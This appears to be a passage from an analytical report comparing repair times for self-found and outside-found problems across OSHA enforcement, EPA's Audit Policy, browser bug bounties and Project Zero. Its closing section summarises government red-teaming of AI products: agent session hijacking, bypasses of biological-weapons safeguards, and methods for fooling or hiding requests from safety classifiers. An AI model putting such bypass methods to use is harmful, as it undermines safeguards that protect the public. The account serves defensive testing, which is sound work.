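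The $50.61 million in penalties was still modest next to the refinery's profit, which was more than $1 billion in 2004, or at least $2.7 million a day. At that rate, the penalties equalled less than 19 days' profit. At $7,000 a day each, the 241 notices would have cost BP almost $1.7 million for each further day of delay, which is a much stronger incentive. But OSHA charged for only 30 days, and because of BP's contest, the penalties did not simply keep growing until the work was done.

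The explosion's effect is almost impossible to separate from OSHA's, because the fine, the settlement and the new attention all followed from the explosion. Comparing a few cases helps a little. The 1992 citation was an outside finding that did not follow a disaster, and it led to no change to the stacks. The accidents of 2004 put less outside pressure on BP, and by the end of that year the refinery had closed only a third of its incident actions. When BP faced both a disaster and a regulator's deadline after March 2005, it promised to remove every open blowdown system handling flammable material at its five American refineries, which its engineers had been proposing at Texas City since 1991.

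Verification may matter as much as the deadline. OSHA had the right to check Amoco's corrections in 1994 but didn't. It inspected BP's work in 2012, after independent experts had reviewed the company's progress. Waiting for that inspection probably lengthened the recorded times, whereas before 2005 the refinery had closed its own items without such a check.

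## Environmental violations in the United States: self-disclosure and inspection

No law set a deadline for fixing the problems that BP's own auditors found at Texas City. In December 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, offered companies lower fines if they met deadlines for reporting and correcting violations they found themselves. A company that reports a violation within 21 days of finding it and corrects it within 60 can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine.

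EPA's discount depends on how soon organisations fix the problems they find, unlike the NRC's new credit for problems that nuclear plants identify themselves. EPA's scheme is therefore a more direct attempt to speed up those fixes.

### The Audit Policy

An EPA fine has a *gravity* component, which punishes the violation, and an *economic benefit* component, which takes back what the company gained from it. Under its current Audit Policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the company meets all but the first. EPA can still collect the economic benefit, though it may waive an insignificant amount. It also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, and it doesn't routinely ask for audit reports.

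EPA lists the conditions on its website:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An environmental audit or compliance management system turned up the violation |
| Voluntary discovery | The company did not find it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required |
| Prompt disclosure | The company tells EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independent discovery | The company finds and reports it before a regulator would probably have identified it |
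| Correction | The company corrects it within 60 days of discovery, in most cases |
| Prevention | The company takes steps to stop it happening again |
| No repeats | The site has had no closely related violation in three years, and the company has had no such pattern across its sites in five |
| No excluded violations | The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or consent agreement |
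| Cooperation | The company cooperates with EPA |

Under the fourth condition, a company normally gets no credit for a problem that the government has already found or was about to find. However, EPA (2021) explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that a company may still qualify if it reported in good faith without knowing about an investigation. Problems found in an audit that EPA suggested may also qualify.

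The time limits start when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, which is stricter than counting from a log entry. In the invented example of the relief valve, they would have started on day 200, when the technician noticed the fault, so the company would have had to report it by day 221 and correct it by day 260. But EPA might never learn what the technician noticed.

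Companies make most disclosures through an online portal and later certify that they have corrected the violation and met the other conditions. EPA verifies that the conditions were met if it decides that a disclosure warrants enforcement action. For most disclosures, then, the company's own certification is the evidence that it met the 60-day limit.

Some violations can't be corrected. For example, a company that has shipped hazardous waste without the required paperwork no longer has the waste. EPA may still reduce the fine if the company has taken measures to prevent a repeat and any other steps needed to remedy the violation, but there is no clear date when the problem was fixed.

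Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to EPA between 1995 and 2020. The 2000 version of EPA's Audit Policy was still in use in early 2026, according to *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a Mondaq legal note from that time.

### When reporting pays

A company that knows about a violation can compare the fine it will pay if it reports with the full fine multiplied by the chance that EPA finds the violation anyway. Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 paper is the standard reference for the idea that a regulator can save on enforcement by making the first amount lower than the second, so that companies come forward. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that the savings may be smaller than they look, because the regulator must still be able to inspect companies that don't report.

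Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, apply this reasoning to the Audit Policy. Let *F* be the full fine, *x* the share of it that is gravity, and *p* the chance of being caught. A company that qualifies for the full discount pays *F*(1 − *x*) if it reports and expects to pay *pF* if it doesn't. It reports when

*x* > 1 − *p*.

On this model, the decision to report depends on how the fine divides between the economic benefit and the gravity component, not on its total size. The telephone company GTE had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The economic benefit was $52,264 and the gravity component was $2.38 million, so reporting made sense for GTE if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2%.

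The formula leaves out the cost of the correction, which matters when a company would otherwise do nothing. Suppose a company faces a fine of $100,000, of which 90% is gravity, and has a 20% chance of being caught. It has two violations: a missing form that costs $1,000 to complete and a leaking tank that costs $15,000 to repair.

| What the company does | Missing form | Leaking tank |
|---|---|---|
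| Keeps quiet and fixes it only if caught | 20% × $101,000 = $20,200 | 20% × $115,000 = $23,000 |
| Reports and fixes it under the Audit Policy | $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 | $10,000 + $15,000 = $25,000 |
| Fixes it quietly, but still risks the full fine for the past violation | $1,000 + $20,000 = $21,000 | $15,000 + $20,000 = $35,000 |
| Fixes it quietly, under a rule that cancels the fine for anything fixed before detection | $1,000 | $15,000 |

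The Audit Policy works for the form because reporting is the cheapest of the first three choices. It does not stop the tank from leaking, because waiting costs $2,000 less than reporting. In practice, a company would have even less reason to disclose the leak, since delaying an expensive repair saves more money and so leaves a larger economic benefit to repay.

According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, Innes argued in 1999 that companies have too little incentive to correct violations until the regulator detects them, and proposed making the fine depend on what the company had already spent on the correction. The last row of the table is a simple version of that idea. Under it, the company fixes both problems at once, and the early repair prevents any damage the tank would have done while the company waited.

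The 75% discount makes reporting much less attractive. If a clerk notices by chance that the form is missing, outside any audit or compliance system, reporting costs $33,500 including the correction, and the company would do better to stay silent and risk being caught.

A change in EPA's enforcement could have a similar effect. On 5 December 2025, the agency's enforcement office told staff to put "compliance first", which meant they should prefer helping companies comply to pursuing long enforcement cases. According to Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026), a law firm article, EPA is promoting the Audit Policy as a main way to do this. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First*, another legal article, says enforcement is no longer the default response to a violation but remains a risk.

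If companies conclude that a fine has become less likely, the discount is worth less to them. In the example, if the chance of being caught and fined falls from 20% to 5%, the expected cost of keeping quiet about the form drops to $5,050, while reporting still costs $11,000. EPA could therefore receive fewer disclosures even if it advertises self-disclosure more.

### Why a company might avoid looking

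These calculations assume that the company already knows about the violation. Often it has to search for violations, which can be a large job. At four facilities in Texas, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks.

An audit creates documents that an inspector or a court may obtain, and it gives employees something to report. In a costly review of its Colorado plant, the brewer Coors found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico use the case to show why companies might prefer not to know about their violations, since the state would not have discovered the emissions without Coors' review.

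To illustrate their argument, suppose a company's plant is doing $60,000 of environmental harm, and the fine is $200,000. EPA has a 30% chance of catching the company if the company has done an audit and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The audit costs $5,000 and the repair costs $40,000, and the company needs the audit to find out what to repair.

The audit would benefit society, since $45,000 of work prevents $60,000 of harm. But the company doesn't do the audit, because without one it has only a 15% chance of paying $200,000, an expected cost of $30,000.

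Doubling the fine would raise the cost of not auditing to $60,000, so the company would do the audit. But it would then face an expected fine of $120,000 for harm worth $60,000, so it would make some repairs that cost more than the damage they prevent. No single fine gives the right incentive both to look for problems and to fix them.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's answer is to charge less when the company has investigated, whether or not it has reported anything. EPA can't easily observe how hard a company has looked, but the way a violation comes to light is a clue. In their example, where EPA's chances of catching a company are again 30% and 15%, internal documents help to expose 70% of the audited companies that EPA catches, but only 20% of the others. Fines of 1⅓ times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't would make the expected fine equal the harm in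 both cases:

- Audited: 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1
- Not audited: 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1

Under the Audit Policy, a company that audits itself gets a reduced penalty only if it discloses the violations it finds. If it kept quiet and was then caught, it would look odd in court to charge it less because its own files prove the violation.

Fear of inspectors can also make companies look harder for violations. EPA cites a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 90% of the companies that did audits said that one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. More than half of respondents said they would audit more in return for lower penalties. These are companies' own accounts of their motives, and the second answer did not commit them to anything. But if the first is even roughly true, the prospect of outside inspection leads companies to fix some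 problems that will appear in the records as self-found, or won't appear at all.

### What companies disclosed

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those in EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. The disclosures covered about 3,400 violations in 137 cases. Ordinary enforcement covered about 19,700 violations in administrative cases, which EPA handles itself, and 1,622 in court cases.

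Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, compared with 17% of violations in ordinary enforcement. The most common disclosed violation, at 58% of the total, was failing to notify the authorities about hazardous substances on site. The most common violation in the administrative cases was discharging pollutants into water without authorisation.

Average fines before any discount were also lower for disclosed violations, at $5,674 each, than in administrative cases ($17,800) or court cases ($527,236). Fines were missing for about half of the ordinary enforcement records, but counting the missing ones as zero would not have changed the conclusion. Disclosed violations also usually drew lower fines than administrative cases under the same law.

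Paperwork is probably quicker to correct than pollution, so the selection effect alone could make disclosed violations look much faster to fix.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer several explanations for why the mix of violations companies disclose differs from the mix inspectors find, but can't choose between them. Fines for paperwork violations probably consist mostly of the gravity component, which is the part EPA waives. Paperwork may also be cheaper to audit. Private citizens can sometimes sue over pollution that a company has admitted, but they have weaker grounds to sue over a late report that it has since filed. Companies might also disclose trivial violations to distract EPA from serious ones.

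Another explanation is that the policy doesn't count violations found through required sampling as voluntary discoveries. Water permits generally require companies to sample what they discharge. If this sampling reveals a violation and EPA takes action, the case goes into the ordinary enforcement group, so that group includes some violations that companies found themselves.

The study covers only the policy's early years, and a few large cases affect its counts. EPA has since changed the incentive for some expensive repairs. Since 2008, companies that have just bought a facility can also avoid the penalty based on the economic benefit of delayed capital spending, if they correct the violation within 60 days or another period that EPA accepts. A new owner who disclosed the leaking tank might then pay little more than the $15,000 repair, which is less than keeping quiet would cost.

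### Accidental releases after disclosure

Facilities that disclosed violations had often received recent attention from regulators. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites earlier work, including another 2008 study by Toffel and Short, that linked self-disclosure to more inspections and enforcement actions. This fits the idea that outside pressure prompts companies to report violations, and perhaps to look for them.

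It also makes a simple comparison between disclosers and other facilities unfair. Toffel and Short therefore matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with others that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, number of violations and enforcement record in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed. They followed these facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after, and compared the change at each discloser with the change at its matches.

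The two outcomes were the number of Clean Air Act inspections and the number of "one-time releases", which are toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Only some of the facilities had to report one-time releases.

| Facilities that disclosed | One-time releases a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
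| Poor record | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance | No detectable change |

Among all disclosers, releases fell by about 0.35 a year, compared with an average of 1.7 a year across the sample beforehand. A "clean record" means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it.

The difference between the two groups is less certain than the table suggests. If disclosure had the same effect on releases in both, a gap this large would still turn up about 6% of the time. The study found no evidence of improvement at facilities with poor records, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

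The fall in reported releases at facilities with clean records may also have other explanations. A company may disclose a violation because new managers have already decided to run the plant better, so the disclosure may not have caused the improvement. Releases had been changing at similar rates in both groups before the disclosures, which is some evidence against this, but it doesn't rule out a change of management in the year of the disclosure. Facilities also report their own releases, and inspectors visited the disclosers less often afterwards, so some of the fall could be underreporting.

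A fall in releases may mean that the company fixed leaks sooner or that better tank maintenance prevented some leaks, so it does not measure repair time either. The official definition of a one-time release also includes chemicals that a facility releases or sends away during clean-up work, so a company that promptly cleaned up an old spill could report more one-time releases for that year.

Stafford found in 2007, using two years of data, that EPA reduced its scrutiny of participating facilities. With fewer visits, inspectors have fewer chances to find new problems, so staff may account for a larger share of the recorded problems found at these sites even if they look no harder than before.

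### Measuring the time to correct a violation

None of these studies timed the corrections. The Audit Policy's deadline can't show how quickly companies fix the problems they find themselves, because a company usually has to correct a violation within 60 days to get the discount. Accepted disclosures will therefore almost always show quick corrections. A company that needs a year to install new pollution controls must get EPA to accept a longer period or give up the discount, and it may decide not to report at all. The slowest corrections of self-found problems would then be missing from the figures.

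A fairer test would follow one kind of violation that is found in both groups and is about equally hard to correct. Federal law requires many facilities to report the toxic chemicals they make or use. Violations of this requirement made up 12.3% of the disclosed violations (roughly 420) and 4.8% of those in administrative cases (roughly 950).

A company corrects this violation by filing the missing report, and EPA can record the day it arrives. It is harder to establish when the violation was found if the company reports it itself. EPA has the date of an inspector's visit on file, but only the company knows when its staff first noticed that a report was missing. A company that wants the discount also has a reason to name a day less than three weeks before it told EPA.

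## Security flaws in Chromium and Firefox: inside and outside finders

EPA usually has to rely on a company to say when its staff first noticed a violation. By contrast, the developers of Mozilla's Firefox browser and of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code for Google Chrome, log security flaws in largely public trackers. An entry shows who reported the flaw and when, how severe the developers thought it was, and when they marked it as fixed.

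Insiders and outsiders report flaws to the same tracker, so one repair system handles both, as at a nuclear plant. The outsiders differ from OSHA's inspectors in that Google and Mozilla invite them to look for flaws and pay them "bug bounties" for valid reports. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome over about three years. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

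*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* covers a longer period, from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium and from 2012 to 2022 for Firefox.

| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| From outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| From insiders | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Mean time to patch, stable releases | 80.73 days | 73.62 days |
| Mean time to patch, development releases | 12.35 days | 103.36 days |

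Ordinary users run stable releases, while most users of development releases are testers and bug hunters. The study gives mean patching times by severity, type of flaw and part of the browser, but not by who reported the flaw. The researchers have published their cleaned data, so someone else should be able to calculate that.

### Sorting insiders from outsiders

The researchers first sorted Chromium reports by email address. They normally counted Google and Chromium addresses as internal, along with ClusterFuzz, Google's automated tool for finding flaws. But one man with a Chromium address had left Google's security team and later collected rewards as an outsider. Other outsiders wrote to Google privately, and staff copied their reports into the tracker. The researchers traced these people by searching the comments for phrases such as "thanks to" and "credits to". They identified the outside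 reporter's address for 98% of the valid external reports.

Firefox's tracker has a tag for outside reports, but it is unreliable. Relying on it would have meant crediting Mozilla with about 650 reports that came from outsiders, equal to about a third of the final outside group.

Most of Chromium's internal reports also come from machines. In an earlier study of the same tracker, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) found that automated tools had filed 7,505 of the 11,632 valid internal reports. Many of these tools are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks.

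Attackers can also reveal a flaw by using it, which is the closest browser equivalent to a self-revealed problem. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* identified 37 such flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, though a looser search in the earlier study found 170 in Chromium. Both searches found only a tiny share of the total, whereas failures and alarms often reveal the serious problems at reactors.

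### How the choice of release distorts the comparison

In Chromium, 78.9% of outside reports concern stable releases, compared with 50.1% of internal ones. Suppose the developers take no notice of who reported a flaw, so that the time to patch depends only on the release. The averages would then be:

- Outsiders: 0.789 × 80.73 + 0.211 × 12.35 ≈ 66.3 days
- Insiders: 0.501 × 80.73 + 0.499 × 12.35 ≈ 46.6 days

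Outsiders' reports would appear to take 20 days longer, purely because of a selection effect.

In Firefox, outsiders' preference for stable releases has the opposite effect, because flaws in stable releases are patched faster there than flaws in development releases. Stable releases account for 57.8% of outside reports and 45.9% of internal ones, and the same calculation gives 86.2 days for outsiders and 89.7 for insiders. Flaws in development releases may appear slower to patch partly because the researchers put every flaw that Mozilla had not listed in a security advisory into that group. It could therefore include minor flaws that nobody was in a hurry to fix.

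The Chromium gap also depends on counting automated reports as internal. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that about 90% of the reports staff filed themselves concerned stable releases, compared with 81% of outside reports. Combining those shares with the same patching times gives about 74 days for staff reports and 68 for outside reports. This mixes figures from two studies, so the six-day difference shouldn't be taken literally, but excluding automated reports reverses which group looks slower.

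Nearly half of the Chromium reports can't enter this calculation at all, because they lack usable information about the release.

### Severity and type of flaw

Browser developers patch severe flaws sooner, unlike the smartphone chipset makers whose patching times bore no meaningful relation to severity.

| Severity | Chromium, mean days to patch | Firefox, mean days to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 24 |
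| High | 38 | 55 |
| Moderate | 47 | 133 |
| Low | 114 | 183 |

These figures combine inside and outside reports. Even if the two groups were matched on severity, they would still differ in the kinds of flaw they report. In Chromium, some of these differences raise the average fix time for outside reports and others lower it.

| What outsiders report more often | Mean days to patch | Effect on outsiders' average |
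|---|---|---|
| Flaws in stable releases | 81, against 12 in development releases | Slower |
| Flaws in the user interface | 82, against 13 in the JavaScript component | Slower |
| Use of memory that the program has already given up | 30, against 50 for reading or writing outside a block of memory | Faster |

The second type of memory error in the last row is the most common one among internal reports, at 32.5%.

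The mix of sources has also changed. Insiders filed 1,908 Chromium reports in 2019 and outsiders filed 1,241, but by 2021 outsiders filed more, with 1,665 reports to insiders' 1,130. If Chromium's developers became faster or slower at fixing flaws over those years, some of that change would look like a difference between insiders and outsiders in a comparison that ignored dates.

### What the tracker's dates leave out

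When an outsider reports a flaw to Google privately, the tracker may record the report date as the day an employee copies the report into it. Sivagnanam and colleagues list this as a source of error in their dates. It makes developers appear to fix outside-found flaws faster than they did. Automated tools create their entries directly, so their reports don't have this delay.

The measured fix time ends when developers mark the flaw as fixed, which is well before users are safe. Half of Chromium's flaws were marked as fixed within 8 days of the first report, but it took 55 days for half of the fixes to appear in a release. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Adrian and danakj, 2024), a developers' mailing-list discussion, notes that the patch date does not show when the fix reached users. The tracker also does not show when the flaw first entered the code, because its record of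 affected versions goes back only to the current stable release.

When two people report the same flaw independently, both studies measure the time to fix from the earliest report, even if the tracker treats a later one as the original. A comparison by source should assign the flaw to whoever filed that earliest report. Otherwise, the time could be measured from an outsider's report but counted in the results for insiders.

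Many reports never lead to a fix. Of the 21,422 security reports that Sivagnanam and colleagues collected, Chromium's developers had marked 6,130, or 29%, as "WontFix". They use this label when they can't reproduce a flaw or the software is working as intended. They had still paid rewards for at least ten of these reports. Mean patching times exclude WontFix reports, and neither study gives the time outsiders and insiders wait for a refusal.

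### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

A bug hunter who reports a flaw for a bounty has little control over when the developers fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, sets a deadline. The policy described in Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has since updated, gives the vendor 90 days to make a fix available to users. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes them on day 90.

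A vendor can get a grace period if it commits to a fix within another 14 days, but publication still comes no later than day 120. Flaws that attackers are already using have a 7-day deadline. Google has made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

Vendors usually meet the deadline. The team's figures run to 29 July 2025, and the first row below is the difference between two sets of totals.

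| When the deadline applied | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Published without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grace period existed | 204 | 169 (83%) | – | 35 (17%) |
| From 13 February 2015 | 1,927 | 1,629 (84.5%) | 238 (12.4%) | 60 (3.1%) |

Project Zero puts the success rate since February 2015 at 96.9%, including fixes made in the grace period. The share of flaws that vendors fixed within the original 90 days hardly changed. The grace period seems mainly to have turned some narrow misses into successes, which is reasonable if a vendor's monthly update falls two days after the deadline. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reports that in 2021 one flaw missed its deadline and 14% needed the grace period.

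The success rate also leaves out flaws that vendors refuse to fix. Project Zero publishes the details of those flaws and marks them "WontFix".

### Whether the threat of publication speeds up repairs

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for fixes. Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years to flaws in the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero picked these favourable examples to assess its own policy, and the industry may have been getting faster anyway. Even so, going from frequent waits of six months to 84.5% of flaws fixed within 90 days is a large change.

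In an independent study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. For example, if publication raised the chance of a patch from 1% a day to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from 69 days to 28. The estimate covers flaws that had become public, whereas Project Zero hopes the threat of publication will be enough. Project Zero has made that threat believable by publishing 95 flaws without a fix.

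This evidence can't show whether vendors were responding to the outsider or to the deadline, because the two came together. Project Zero's work on Google's own products could help separate them. Its members work for Google, but they report flaws in Chrome and Android through the same process as outside researchers. The Chromium studies would probably have counted those reports as internal, because they classified reports mainly by email address. If Chrome's developers fix the flaws Project Zero reports faster than similar flaws reported by other Google staff, the deadline is a more likely explanation than the finder's employer.

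Deadlines may also take effort away from other work. Project Zero says it understands that some vendors have prioritised its reports over others that have no deadline. It argues that more researchers should set deadlines, which would push vendors to rank flaws by their impact and hire enough people. That might work for a large company, but if every report is urgent, deadlines no longer help vendors decide what to fix first.

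### Haste and bad patches

A common objection to deadlines is that hurried developers write bad patches. Li and Paxson studied more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes fail to remove the flaw fully, and found that nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software in some way. Project Zero says that several first patches for flaws it reported were incomplete or introduced another flaw. None of this evidence separates hurried fixes from unhurried ones, so it doesn't show that haste caused the problems.

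An invented example helps to judge the possible harm of rushing fixes. A deadline cuts the time developers take to fix a flaw from 180 days to 90, but doubles the share of fixes that fail from 7% to 14%. Each failed fix leaves the flaw open for another 180 days.

- Without a deadline: 180 + 0.07 × 180 = 192.6 days of exposure on average
- With a deadline: 90 + 0.14 × 180 = 115.2 days

The deadline would make the average exposure longer only if the failure rate reached 57%. This calculation counts only days of exposure, not the harm done when a patch crashes a hospital's computers or the risk that a failed patch can show attackers where to look.

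A patch can reveal a flaw to attackers if it appears in public source code before users receive it. Li and Paxson found that anyone watching open-source code could often learn of a flaw weeks or months before it was publicly announced and the patch was released. Project Zero therefore treats a public fix in the source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw.

In the same study, a third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years before developers fixed them. Cutting the repair time from 180 days to 90 would shorten such a flaw's time in the code by less than a tenth. Finding it a year earlier would shorten that time much more.

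### Early notice from 2025

In July 2025 Project Zero started a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement lists the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The 90-day and 30-day periods stay the same.

The trial is meant for flaws in components that other companies build into their products. A chip maker may fix its driver within 90 days, but a phone stays vulnerable until its maker includes the new driver in an update and the owner installs it. Willis calls the phone maker's delay the "upstream patch gap". Early notice lets the phone maker ask the chip maker about the coming fix. Willis admits that early notice may only bring unwelcome attention to vendors that don't supply other companies, but he says these vendors now receive a minority of the team's reports.

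The announcements are also useful for measuring repair times, because they include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which makes them well suited to survival analysis. For instance, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The previous year's list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, also records whether the vendor asked for a grace period. However, outsiders found all of these flaws, and most vendors publish no matching list of the flaws their own staff find. Schoen has urged vendors to publish how long they take to fix flaws that outsiders report, and figures for the flaws vendors find themselves would be just as useful.

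### When reports outnumber the people who can fix them

Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind that uses AI to find flaws, is testing the same early-notice policy. The 90-day deadline was developed around the work of human researchers. From February 2015 to July 2025, Project Zero's reports averaged about 184 a year, spread over many vendors. An AI system may be able to produce reports much faster, but software maintainers still have to check each one and write, test and release a fix.

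Chromium's automated tools filed about 600 valid reports a year between 2008 and early 2021. Google employs people to handle these reports, and they can sometimes handle many at once. On one day in July 2014, ClusterFuzz, one of these tools, used a new memory checker to report 113 flaws, and developers marked them all as fixed at nearly the same moment. Sivagnanam and colleagues left these flaws out of parts of their timing analysis because so many nearly identical repair times would have distorted the results.

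A small project can't count on anything similar. Suppose its maintainers can fix ten flaws a week and find eight themselves, so they keep up. An outside group then starts using an AI system that sends them another 22 valid reports a week, and the backlog grows by 20 a week. If the maintainers take reports in order, a flaw reported six months later has 520 ahead of it and waits a year. Reports that arrive from about the seventh week onwards miss a 90-day deadline, although each fix takes no more work than before.

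In the long run, these maintainers can fix at most a third of what they receive, however willing they are. A low share fixed may therefore reflect how few of them there are more than their attitude to outsiders. The same caution applies to the low share of bulk reports that owners had fixed in Lbath and colleagues' figures.

False or trivial reports make the backlog worse. If checking a report takes a tenth of the work of fixing a flaw, checking the 30 weekly reports takes as long as fixing three flaws, and the maintainers can fix only seven a week. An outside group could help by checking its findings before reporting them, sending the most serious first and including a tested patch with each. Project Zero already suggests patches for many of the flaws it reports.

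Each week, maintainers receive 22 outside reports and find eight flaws themselves, but they have time to fix ten flaws at most. If only the outside reports carried deadlines, maintainers who put those first would never get to the flaws they found themselves.

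## Outside tests of AI models and the fixes that followed

Browser developers can usually fix a flaw by rewriting the faulty code. Many faults in AI models can't be fixed this way because they come from training and not from any particular line of code. The developer has to retrain the model or add something around it that blocks the bad results. Face-analysis software was an early case in which researchers could see how companies respond when outsiders publish such a fault.

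### Face-analysis products, 2018 to 2020

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They compared error rates by gender and skin tone on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament. They named the companies when they published the results.

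For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the same three companies' products in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii | Yes | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points |
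| Amazon | No | 31.37% | 8.66% |
| Kairos | No | 22.50% | 6.60% |

*Actionable Auditing* reports that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. One of them cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 30.4 percentage points, so its earlier rate must have been at least that high. Amazon's product still had an error rate of about 30% for the same group in August 2018.

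This is fairly good evidence that companies respond to bad publicity, and outsiders confirmed the improvement by running the test again. But the first round didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The three named companies may have been planning new versions anyway.

Amazon also released an update after the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (2020), a further audit, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited both. This gives some support to the idea that publicity leads to fixes, but it also suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders measure.

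None of this evidence compares faults found by outsiders with faults companies found themselves. The audits don't show which faults the companies' own staff had noticed, or when. If a company's engineers already knew that its product did badly on darker-skinned women, the fault was self-found under the definitions used here, and the seven months don't include the time they had already known about it.

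### Government testers and the flaws of 2025

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies take part voluntarily, so the testers cannot set a deadline for a fix and fine a company for each day of delay, as OSHA can.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported its attack immediately and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

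That is extremely fast by the standards of the other industries, but this was a favourable case. The two flaws were conventional software flaws, which CAISI had combined with a trick on the AI model. OpenAI also runs the product itself, so it doesn't have to wait for users to install an update. CAISI had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and reported them after building an attack that worked about half the time. The one day therefore doesn't include the time CAISI took to realise the flaws mattered.

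OpenAI is also the only source for the one-day figure, and it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, praised "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, AISI looked for ways round the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to help make biological weapons. This work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again.

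OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix the reported problems, but the repeated testing was a way to check the fixes. According to OpenAI, AISI judged the whole system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have detected and banned a real attacker before they found one. AISI published only a short note, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which has no dates or test results.

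Both institutes also tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen for attempts to get forbidden help from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses the institutes found, some before release and some after.

| Weakness | Who found it | What the company says it did | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
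| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Fixed them | One business day |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards | AISI | Changed the product, its enforcement of policy and its classifiers | Not given |
| False claims in a request could fool Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and AISI | Patched them | Not given |
| A general method for hiding forbidden requests from Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and AISI | Redesigned its safeguards | Not given |
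| An attack refined by an automated system | CAISI and AISI | Was still using it to improve its safeguards | Unfinished when Anthropic wrote |

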